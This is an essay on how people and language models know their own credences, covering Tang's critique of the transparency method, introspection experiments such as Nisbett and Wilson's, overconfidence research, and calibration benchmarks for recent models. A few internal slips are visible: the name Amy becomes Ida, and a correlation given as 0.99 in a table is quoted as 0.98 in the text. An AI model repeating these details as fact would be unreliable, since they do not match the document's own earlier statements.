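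Tang thinks Siti's half-heard remark doesn't change the evidence enough to bring the evidential probability back to the middle. If the medical evidence strongly supports a benign tumour, it still does after Callum learns that a colleague thinks the answer is clear one way or the other. A defender of the method might instead count only the evidence whose force Callum understands, but Callum would then have to ask what he understands, which is a question about his own mind.

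Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, offers a different solution by defending the view that a credence is a thought about evidential probability. On this view, being 50% confident of rain is thinking that rain is 50% probable. Tang sets this view aside as implausible, but he concedes that, if it were right, the transparency of credences would be a special case of the transparency of full beliefs. Cases like Callum's are a standard objection to the view, because Callum doesn't believe that the probability is 50%. Lennertz replies that the thought may be an acceptance, not a belief. Accepting a claim, in this sense, means letting it guide one's actions in a particular context without being committed to its truth. Callum could accept that the tumour is 50% likely to be benign while he decides whether to order another test, even though he believes that the true figure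 is much higher or much lower.

This may save the view that credences are thoughts about probability, but it helps the transparency method less. When Callum asks what the evidential probability is, his honest answer is still "very high or very low". To arrive at 50%, he has to ask a question about himself, namely which figure he is working with.

### Averaging over the possible answers

Callum could try to allow for his uncertainty by taking an average. Suppose that the evidential probability is 0.9 if Siti said "likely" and 0.1 if she said "unlikely". If he thinks the two are equally probable, he gets

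0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

which is his credence. People do seem to reason in this way. Lennertz quotes an example from Konek about a woman called Amy, who has learned that her package was delivered if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. She can't tell whether the claim is true, so she weighs the two possibilities and ends up with a middling credence that the package has arrived.

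To choose the right weights, Callum has to know how confident he is about what Siti said, so he still has to answer a question about his own mind. If he were 70% confident that Siti said "likely", the average would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The two possible evidential probabilities are the same as in the previous calculation, and only his confidence about what he heard has changed.

He could apply the method again and ask how likely it is that Siti said "likely". But his total evidence includes the medical evidence she was judging, so the answer doesn't depend only on Siti and the noise. If the medical evidence strongly supports a benign tumour, it also strongly supports the claim that a competent senior doctor would have said so. The evidential probability that she said "likely" is therefore also high or low, and he doesn't know which. The problem is even clearer with Ida's mathematical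 statement, where the only possible values are 1 and 0. The average is then the weight she puts on 1, which is her credence in the statement, so she would need to know her credence before she could calculate it.

Averaging is a sensible way to form a credence, and perhaps the way Callum should form his, but it doesn't explain how he knows the credence he already has.

A more modest claim avoids some of these cases. Nico Silins holds that judging that p gives a person immediate justification for believing that she believes p. Tang constructs a parallel claim for credences, on which judging that p is 80% likely justifies a person in believing she is 80% confident that p. Callum and Ida are not counterexamples to this claim, because neither judges that the probability has a particular value. But for the same reason, the claim can't explain how they know their credences, and Tang thinks there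 are many cases like theirs.

### If "80% likely" only expresses confidence

In all of his examples, Tang treats "p is 80% likely" as a claim about the world that could be true or false. Expressivists about probability think this misunderstands what speakers are doing. Someone who says "Birds fly" describes birds and expresses a belief without mentioning it. On the expressivist view, someone who says "Ed is probably late" similarly expresses a high credence that Ed is late, without describing her own mind or reporting an objective probability.

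Tang argues that expressivism doesn't support the transparency method. If saying that p is 80% likely merely expresses 80% confidence in p, the speaker hasn't made a judgement about p from which she could learn how confident she is. "How likely is it?" and "How confident are you?" then both get her to express or report the same state.

Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, uses expressivism to make the method work. He proposes that a person can move from the judgement "There will probably be a war" to the conclusion "I have a high degree of belief that there will be a war." He treats this step as safe because he adopts Seth Yalcin and Stephen Schiffer's idea that thinking p probable is the same state as having a high credence in p. Dogramaci states explicitly that the step does not depend on objective chance. Someone can say that there is "half a chance" of heads even if she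 knows that the coin is weighted towards one side.

None of Tang's cases is a counterexample to this version. A person who has forgotten her evidence can still say "It's probably true", Ida can say the same of her mathematical statement, and Callum can say that it could go either way. This version can also reveal more than a rough level of confidence. Suppose a woman is certain that a die will land on a number from 1 to 6, and would say that this is twice as likely as its landing on an even number. Her credence in an even number is then 0.5. If she would also say that 2, 4 and 6 are each a third as likely as an even number, her credences in those three outcomes add up to 0.5, as the laws of probability require. Dogramaci admits that he has no such account for outcomes that don't divide neatly, such as a win for the home team and a win for the visitors.

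Dogramaci and Tang disagree partly about what the method has to achieve. Tang wants a judgement about the world that is distinct from the credence and can reveal it. Dogramaci needs only a way for a person to learn her credence while thinking about the war instead of herself, and expressivism provides one. But if expressivism is right, asking her both how likely war is and how confident she is can't serve as an independent check, because answering "80%" each time expresses the same state twice. Gertler's objection also applies, because the person may have formed the judgement that war is probable only when someone asked.

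People may know their credences in some other way. Dogramaci thinks that a mental scanner of the kind Armstrong described could detect degrees of belief as well as beliefs, if people have a good enough one. Peter Carruthers holds that people work out their own attitudes largely as they work out other people's, by interpreting what they observe, including their own inner speech. On this view, catching oneself thinking "There will probably be a war" would be evidence of a high credence. Bayesians, who model belief with probabilities, usually hold that people have no special access to their own credences and that anyone's credences have to be inferred from their choices. Dogramaci objects that more than one combination of credences and desires will fit the same choices, unless one simply assumes that the credences obey the laws of probability.

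Tang asks why, if we need a scanner to detect credences, the same scanner wouldn't also detect full beliefs. If it did, the transparency method would have little to explain. This is a fair challenge to anyone who, like Byrne, hopes for a single account of self-knowledge, though it doesn't show that the method fails for full beliefs. One could also deny that people know their credences very well. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush 2016) argues that even someone who is badly wrong about her own beliefs needn't be open to a set of bets that she is sure to lose, so rationality may not require such knowledge. But Tang's argument needs only cases like Callum's, and it would be odd to insist that Callum doesn't know he is undecided.

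### Whether a language model has a credence to report

Philosophers in this debate mostly assume that people have credences, and ask how people know what their credences are. It is not clear that language models have credences at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, separate three issues: what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75% confident, whether models have credences, and whether the usual methods would measure them.

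Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model has a degree of confidence. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and medicine, not just in claims about which word comes next, which counts against reading "75% confident" as shorthand for the probability of the next token. Another possible reading is that the number is merely a useful output, which a developer can calibrate without caring whether anything in the model corresponds to it. Keeling and Street reply that researchers often say they want honest models, and that researchers distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This shows that some researchers intend the literal reading. It is weaker evidence about what a particular measurement means, since someone can hope to build a model that reports its credences without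 claiming that today's figure is one. Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may not be speaking literally.

Their metaphysical claim is that models may have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They take credences to be internal psychological states that help explain what a system does, and they think a computer could have them if a state counts as a credence because of its role rather than its material. They set aside a model's own reports because training on human text would lead it to produce such reports whether or not it had credences.

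Better evidence might come from what models can do. A model can find its way around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers have also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones at better than chance. Keeling and Street accept that these activations contain information about truth, but point out that a probe could also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. Tang (2014), in *Intentionality and partial belief*, raises a related difficulty for people, arguing that certain theories of how a belief comes to be about something are hard to extend to credences. So a probe that separates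 truths from falsehoods is a start, but researchers would also want to find a quantity that rises and falls with the evidence and affects what the model does.

### Whether the usual methods would measure it

The epistemic claim is that, even if models have credences, the usual methods may not detect them. Because sampling is random, a model that says "75%" might have said "90%" on another run. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly show what the credence is. This is also true of people, who give slightly different figures on different occasions. Averaging noisy reports can still be informative, and Keeling and Street suggest that the distribution of many reports might reveal a credence.

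Repeated sampling is a flawed way to measure a model's credence because the user's settings affect the result. Suppose a model chooses between "Yes" and "No", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The model then says "Yes" 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 67% of the time at a temperature of 2. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 at temperature 1, only "Yes" is left, so the model says it every time. These settings don't change the model itself or, presumably, any credence it has.

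Keeling and Street think one can solve this problem by using the temperature at which the model was trained, normally 1, and by sampling from every token. But they think we still lack a reason to believe that the resulting frequencies reflect a credence. If a model is asked who directed *Fight Club* and says "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 runs, it clearly has a strong tendency to give that answer, but we need a further argument to show that this tendency is a 95% credence that Fincher directed it.

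Reading token probabilities directly avoids sampling, but it requires a rule for turning probabilities of words into a credence in a claim. Suppose that someone asks a model "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the probabilities of its next token are 0.60 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Sure", 0.10 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.08 for irrelevant words such as "triangle". Keeling and Street consider three rules, which give three different credences:

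| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of all words that mean yes | 0.60 + 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Share of yes-words among yes-words and no-words | 0.70 ÷ 0.80 | 0.875 |

The first rule leaves out "Sure", which means the same as "Yes". The second counts the 0.08 probability on irrelevant words against the claim. The third excludes those words, but it also excludes "Probably", which is a valid answer. It is not obvious how to include "Probably", because it already expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can also change the figures, even though the meaning is the same.

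These are strong objections to the claim that a credence is one of these numbers. They are weaker objections to the claim that the numbers are evidence of a credence, since a measure can be useful without being exact. One could, for instance, average over many wordings of the question. But researchers normally test a measure against a more trustworthy one, and nobody has an independent measure of a model's credences. Researchers can compare the measures only with one another, or with whether the answers are correct.

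Tang rejected "Is it the case that p?" as a way to learn a credence because a yes or a no doesn't come in degrees. A researcher who asks a model rather than a person can read a degree from the probability of "Yes". But the researcher learns this number by inspecting the model from outside, and the model itself may be unable to report it.

Tang doesn't discuss language models, but his case of forgotten evidence resembles a model recalling a fact. A model can name Fincher without looking anything up because training on many documents adjusted its weights. It normally can't go back to those documents, compare them or identify which ones mattered. If someone asks it what the evidence supports, it has little to review, and any credence it has would be like the 70% that remains after a person has forgotten the conversation. The resemblance is imperfect because a model may recall related facts,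 such as other films by the same director, and reason from them. The resemblance disappears when the user pastes in an article about the film, since the model can then judge how well the article supports the claim.

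## Experiments on people who report their confidence or their reasons

Nobody has an independent measure of a person's credences either, but psychologists can compare what people say about themselves with what actually influenced them, what they do later, and whether their answers are right.

### What people say influenced them

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

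In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first thing that came to mind in various categories. Memorising "ocean-moon", for instance, made students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Students explained naming Tide by saying that it was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly whether the word pairs had affected their answers, about a third of the students said they probably had. But for some answers nobody reported an effect, while for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

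These examples show that people can be wrong about why they did something, but they don't show where people's explanations come from. A person with real but imperfect insight into her own mind would also make mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

The 1977 paper also reports a more informative experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said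 how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Because different readers saw different details, the researchers could calculate each detail's actual effect by comparing the average ratings with and without it.

A separate group of observers never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

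| Judgement | Readers' reports with actual effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports about intelligence had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, but the observers' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so the readers could have reported the effects accurately without any insight into their own thinking. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little to do with the actual effects but closely matched the observers' guesses. Both groups seem to have worked out which details would plausibly influence the judgements.

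Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Researchers have since adapted this test of privileged access to language models by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does.

Each correlation in the experiment is based on only five average effects, and averages hide differences between people. One reader may have correctly reported that the spilled coffee annoyed her, and another that it made the applicant more likeable. The researchers could not check either report, because each reader saw only one version of the file. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and did not rule out demand characteristics, which are cues about what the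 experimenter expects. It also calls the comparison with observers confounded. For example, readers and observers who both gave the answers that seemed to be expected would agree even if the readers did have access to their own thinking.

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is also about why people think what they do, not what they think. They quote the psychologist George Miller's remark that the result of thinking, not the process, appears in consciousness. The economist could be wrong about what led her to put the chance of a recession at 30% and still know that 30% is her estimate.

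### Later tests with and without observers

Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the job-applicant experiment with 96 business students and three of the five details. They told half of the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, and those students' reports again had little relation to the actual effects (a correlation of 0.25). They told the other half to remember as many details as possible, and their reports matched the effects almost perfectly (0.97).

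Beauvois and Cambon suggest that students who form an impression make many small judgements as they read and can't reconstruct them later. Students who memorise the file make up their minds only when the experimenter asks them to, so they use their general theories about what each detail shows about a person. They then use the same theories to explain their judgements. In support of this, the memorising group's actual judgements correlated at 0.85 with the influences the other group reported. People can therefore accurately explain a judgement they have just formed, even if they know little about how they form judgements in general. The study had no observers, so it can't show whether the memorising group knew anything an outsider couldn't have guessed.

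A much larger study did find an advantage over observers. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 people for each of three experiments. Each person made 100 choices between two rental homes or, in one experiment, two films. The options differed in nine features, such as size and traffic noise for homes, and plot and dialogue for films. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes and 0.57 in the one on films.

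Morris and colleagues then showed each of about 420 observers all the choices that one of these people had made, and paid observers more if they described the person's weights accurately. This was a harder test of privileged access than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers had only a brief description. The observers' average correlations were still lower, at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who had made the choices were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the method they had used, such as deciding on a single feature, but most of them did not describe it entirely correctly.

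There are reasons for caution. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they made their choices, which people rarely do in everyday life. About half of those who chose between homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, though the average correlations for the other participants were still 0.75 and 0.82. A woman who hates traffic would also have known this before the experiment, so she could have privileged knowledge of her preferences without having observed how she made her choices. Morris and colleagues found that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were describing. This makes it less likely that participants were relying on beliefs common in their social group, but it doesn't rule out that they were relying on knowledge of their own long-standing tastes.

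The two sets of results are compatible. People seem to know fairly well how much weight they give to features they are deliberately comparing, but they overlook influences they would not regard as reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings. A credence might depend on both kinds. The economist may know that she gave the employment figures a lot of weight without knowing that the order in which she read them also affected her credence.

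### Analysing reasons before reporting an attitude

In experiments published in 1984 and 1989, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some people to analyse why they felt as they did about something before stating their attitude to it. The attitudes these people stated predicted their later behaviour less well than those stated by people who had not analysed their reasons. In one experiment, people who were dating rated how well their relationship was going. Ratings from those who had first listed reasons predicted less well whether the couple would still be together months later. Gertler's Lucy, who thinks about her partner's finances and concludes that they will never marry, is a fictional example of the same effect.

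Nisbett and Wilson's earlier work suggests an explanation. People asked for reasons come up with plausible ones that are easy to put into words. If these reasons happen to favour one side, people may report an attitude that fits them better than it fits how they feel.

These experiments less clearly support the objection that considering a question changes the belief. If people's attitudes had changed permanently, they would presumably have acted on the new ones, as their reports predicted. But the reports predicted behaviour less well after reflection, which suggests that the old attitudes survived. Reflection may have briefly given people a new attitude, which they reported correctly, or it may have led them to misdescribe an attitude that never changed. Either way, it made their reports a worse guide to their lasting attitudes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a person's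 considered answer can differ from what she thought before, but weaker evidence that the question gave her a new belief.

A 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, provides better evidence of a real change. Students wrote essays against their own views, believing they were free to refuse, and their attitudes moved towards the position in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new attitude as the one they had held all along. Students in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. Arguing one side in an essay is not the same as weighing the evidence, but the result suggests that a person may not notice when thinking about a question has changed her mind. If so, asking her afterwards what she used to think won't recover her earlier view.

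A defender of the transparency method can reply that Wilson's participants were not using it. "Why do you feel this way about your partner?" is a question about oneself, while someone using the method would consider whether the relationship is a good one. The participants were also reporting feelings, which may be easier to disturb than beliefs about facts. But someone who considers whether a relationship will last also has to think of reasons, and the ones that come to mind most easily may again be unrepresentative. These experiments don't show whether the same thing happens with ordinary factual beliefs.

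### Listing reasons against an answer

On factual questions, psychologists can compare how confident people say they are with how often they are right. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) starts from the common finding that people are overconfident. In earlier studies, people who said they were 90% sure were right only about 75% of the time, and people who said they were certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

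Koriat and colleagues considered that the error might arise in a person's internal sense of how doubtful an answer is, or in converting that sense into a number. If conversion were the only problem, people could correct it by learning to give lower numbers. In an earlier training study, feedback did improve calibration, and almost all of the improvement came after the first session. But it did not carry over to questions with different content, so conversion did not seem to be the whole problem. The researchers suspected that people look mainly for evidence in favour of the answer they prefer.

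To test this, they gave 73 volunteers ten general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave a probability from 0.5 to 1 that it was right. They then answered ten more questions of similar difficulty, but first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. The table gives the results for the 68 people with usable data. The calibration error in the table is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is not comparable with the ECE.

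| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 0.629 | 0.669 |
| Average confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 |
| Overconfidence | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 0.063. Of this, 0.023 came from people becoming slightly less confident and 0.040 from their choosing the right answer slightly more often. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own, so it may have been partly luck.

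A second experiment with 200 volunteers tested which kind of reason was responsible. After choosing an answer, people wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each, and then gave their confidence. Writing a reason in favour had almost no effect on the calibration error (0.020 without reasons and 0.018 with them). Writing a reason against reduced it from 0.015 to 0.009. Koriat and colleagues conclude that people already think of supporting reasons unprompted, so only the opposing ones add anything. In the first experiment, too, people's confidence depended mainly on the amount and strength of the evidence for the answer they had chosen.

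The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved from 0.012 to 0.006. This change was not statistically significant, but it was as large as the improvement from writing only an opposing reason, so the experiment provides little evidence that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit. But another group of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, did not improve.

The finding has not held up well since. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite studies from 1982 and 1992 that had difficulty replicating it. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) tried a similar technique with lawyers predicting whether they would achieve their goals in a case. Some first thought of reasons they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration. This was not an exact replication, since lawyers may be more attached to their own cases than students are to a quiz.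 Still, listing opposing reasons does not reliably correct overconfidence.

Even if writing down a reason for doubt does improve calibration, this does not contradict Wilson's results, because the two groups of researchers judged reports by different standards. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that the Sabines were Roman, writes down a reason for doubt and then says 75%. The new figure may be better calibrated, but it describes less accurately how sure she was before she wrote the reason. Wilson and colleagues measured something closer to this second kind of accuracy, using later behaviour as evidence of the attitude people already had. They could not have used the first standard, because no fact about the world could show whether it was correct to like one's partner.

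Koriat and colleagues compared people's confidence on questions for which they had listed reasons with their confidence on different questions for which they hadn't. They didn't record people's confidence on a question before asking for reasons, so we can't tell from their results how much listing reasons changed people's credences and how much it only helped them express the credences they already had. An experiment could ask for confidence both before and after the reasons, but people might then stick to their first figure to be consistent.

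### Confidence in each answer and in the total

People can seem overconfident or well calibrated depending on whether they judge single answers or estimate their total score. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting asked people how confident they were in each answer on a general-knowledge test, and how many of their answers they thought were right. On average, people were too confident in single answers but did not overestimate how many they had right.

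These two responses are inconsistent if both express credences. A person should expect her number of right answers to equal the sum of her confidences in the individual answers. Someone who answers 50 questions with an average confidence of 75% should expect 37.5 right answers. If she says that she probably got 30 right, that implies an average confidence of 60%.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the difference by the information people use. As Sieck and colleagues summarise the theory, a person who doesn't know an answer thinks of a class of similar things and looks for a clue that usually works for that class. Asked which of two cities is larger, she might reason that cities with a top football team are usually larger than those without one. If this is true of 80% of pairs of cities, she says she is 80% sure. When she estimates her total score, she thinks instead about how well she normally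 does on similar tests. Neither judgment requires her to look up a stored confidence.

On this theory, people are overconfident about single answers because researchers choose tricky questions. If a test contains an unusual number of large cities without a top team, the clue may give the right answer to only 60% of the questions. The person's 80% confidence is then accurate for cities in general but too high for the test. Sieck and colleagues mention a 1987 experiment that supports this idea, in which people became less overconfident after getting feedback on a few especially hard questions at the start, presumably because they then expected more hard questions. The theory also fits the hard-easy effect, which *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes as people's tendency to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. But Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky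 showed in 1992 that the selection of questions doesn't explain all overconfidence.

### Random error and the form of the question

Some apparent overconfidence may result from random error in the numbers people give. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 in each of her answers to 100 questions, and 70 of the answers are right. She reports 0.8 for a random half of the answers and 0.6 for the rest. About 70% of the answers in each group will be right, so she will look overconfident when she says 0.8 and underconfident when she says 0.6, even though her credences are perfectly calibrated.

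In this example her average confidence is still correct. But on two-choice questions the scale usually starts at 0.5, so any error in her confidence about a pure guess makes it too high. If she says 0.5 for half of her guesses and 0.6 for the rest, her average confidence is 0.55, though only half of the guesses are right.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson concluded in 2000 that random error and the selection of questions are together enough to explain the overconfidence in existing studies, without the biased search for evidence that Koriat and colleagues had proposed. Harvey (1997) had already objected that people who argue from random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

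According to Sieck and colleagues, several studies have found that people are less overconfident when they choose between two answers and then rate their choice from 50% to 100% than when they rate one of the answers from 0% to 100% without choosing. Sieck and colleagues tested a third format in two experiments. People chose an answer, then saw the question again with only one of the options and rated how likely it was to be true, as if they had never seen the other. They then did the same for the other option. This reduced their confidence and their overconfidence.

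Sieck and colleagues think that people usually choose the option that feels more familiar, explain to themselves why it is true and hardly consider the alternative. They think that rating each option separately makes people look for an explanation of the other one too. Gigerenzer's theory doesn't predict the drop in overconfidence, because in that theory the clue that determines a person's answer also determines her confidence, however the researcher asks for it. The drop fits Koriat and colleagues' idea that people neglect evidence against their answers, although the benefit of Koriat's own method for correcting this has been hard to replicate. But any format that lowers people's confidence ratings will reduce overconfidence on average, so the drop alone doesn't show that people got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

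The two explanations have opposite implications for self-report. If the problem is random error, a person's credences may be well calibrated even though her reports misstate them, whereas if the problem is neglected evidence, she may faithfully report a credence that is too high. Her stated confidence and her right and wrong answers can look the same in both cases. Averaging several reports of the same credence would remove much of the random error but not the effect of neglected evidence.

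## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Researchers test language models much as Koriat and colleagues tested their volunteers, by comparing confidence with accuracy. Results from different years are hard to compare because early researchers mostly measured confidence by token probabilities, while those testing commercial models now usually ask the model to give its confidence as a number.

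### The first tests, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues studied mostly base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks when they saw the lettered options before choosing. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

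When the prompt contained no worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. Presumably this let the model take into account how much its answers varied, which would make this version of P(True) partly a measure of agreement among sampled answers.

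The researchers trained a model to produce P(IK), its estimate of whether it will get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and used the share of correct answers as the training target. They tested the trained model on new trivia questions and on other tasks, then repeated the training with four kinds of task. In the table, AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model gets right more than half the time from the rest.

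| Task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on the first four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, was most trustworthy on the kinds of question the model had trained on. After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the probabilities themselves were badly off. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities almost everywhere, so its estimates were poorly calibrated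 and didn't distinguish well between questions it could and couldn't answer.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. Its stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even on new types of problem. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as a number, without training them to do so. On three sets of factual questions, these numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often halving the expected calibration error. However, the probabilities were a weak baseline, because training a model to be an assistant can make its probabilities less well calibrated.

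*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that models were overconfident and that most stated confidences fell between 80 and 100, according to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) adds that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence in Xiong's tests. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability. For one model, the two clearly rose together on one dataset but were almost unrelated on another.

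None of these models is current. Newer ones are more accurate, and many write out long reasoning before they answer.

### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for exact words from well-known books. The rest asked for facts that nobody could work out without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 means guessing at random among the four options.

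The table gives results for seven of the models and for one human volunteer. The last column is the Brier score that each would have got by always stating its average accuracy, which is *a* × (1 − *a*) for an accuracy of *a*.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
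| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't give AUROC, but the last two columns contain some evidence about discrimination. A model can beat the constant score only if it is, on average, more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Twelve of the 15 models beat it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini got there partly by answering more questions correctly. Its confidences improved on the constant score by 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Opus.

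The paper uses a different baseline, the 0.1875 that a random guesser would score by always stating 25% confidence. Five models do worse than that, but this doesn't mean they are less accurate than the guesser. The guesser is wrong three times in four, and it scores well because it never claims more than a 25% chance of being right. Claude Opus 4.1 scores slightly worse even though it answers two thirds of the questions correctly and its confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

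Larger models generally had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. GPT-5 also did better with standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than with low effort (0.141). Newer models did not always do better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the Gemini 2.5 models. The comparison with people is weak because it involves one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

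At least one newer model is still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from September 2026, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. When the relevant evidence was "buried", 26 of its 123 answers were wrong. It gave 22 of those 26 a confidence of 90 or more, so a user who checked only the answers below 90 would have caught four errors. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was "clean" and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

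Calibration errors are much larger on questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models about invented people and places, events after their training, very obscure facts, and documents that lacked the answer. They collected the answers in August 2026 with extended reasoning switched off, and measured calibration only on unhedged answers. The ECE was 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.37 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.55 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B.

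These figures can't be compared with those from ConfidenceBench. For half of the questions, any direct answer counted as wrong, so any confidence in it added to the error. The study shows that declining to answer and being calibrated are different skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged on 86% of the questions, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 5, but when it did answer, its ECE was 0.42.

Some open models are overconfident even on less unusual tests. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidences 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One of the models tested, Gemma-3-4B, answered 16% of the questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability.

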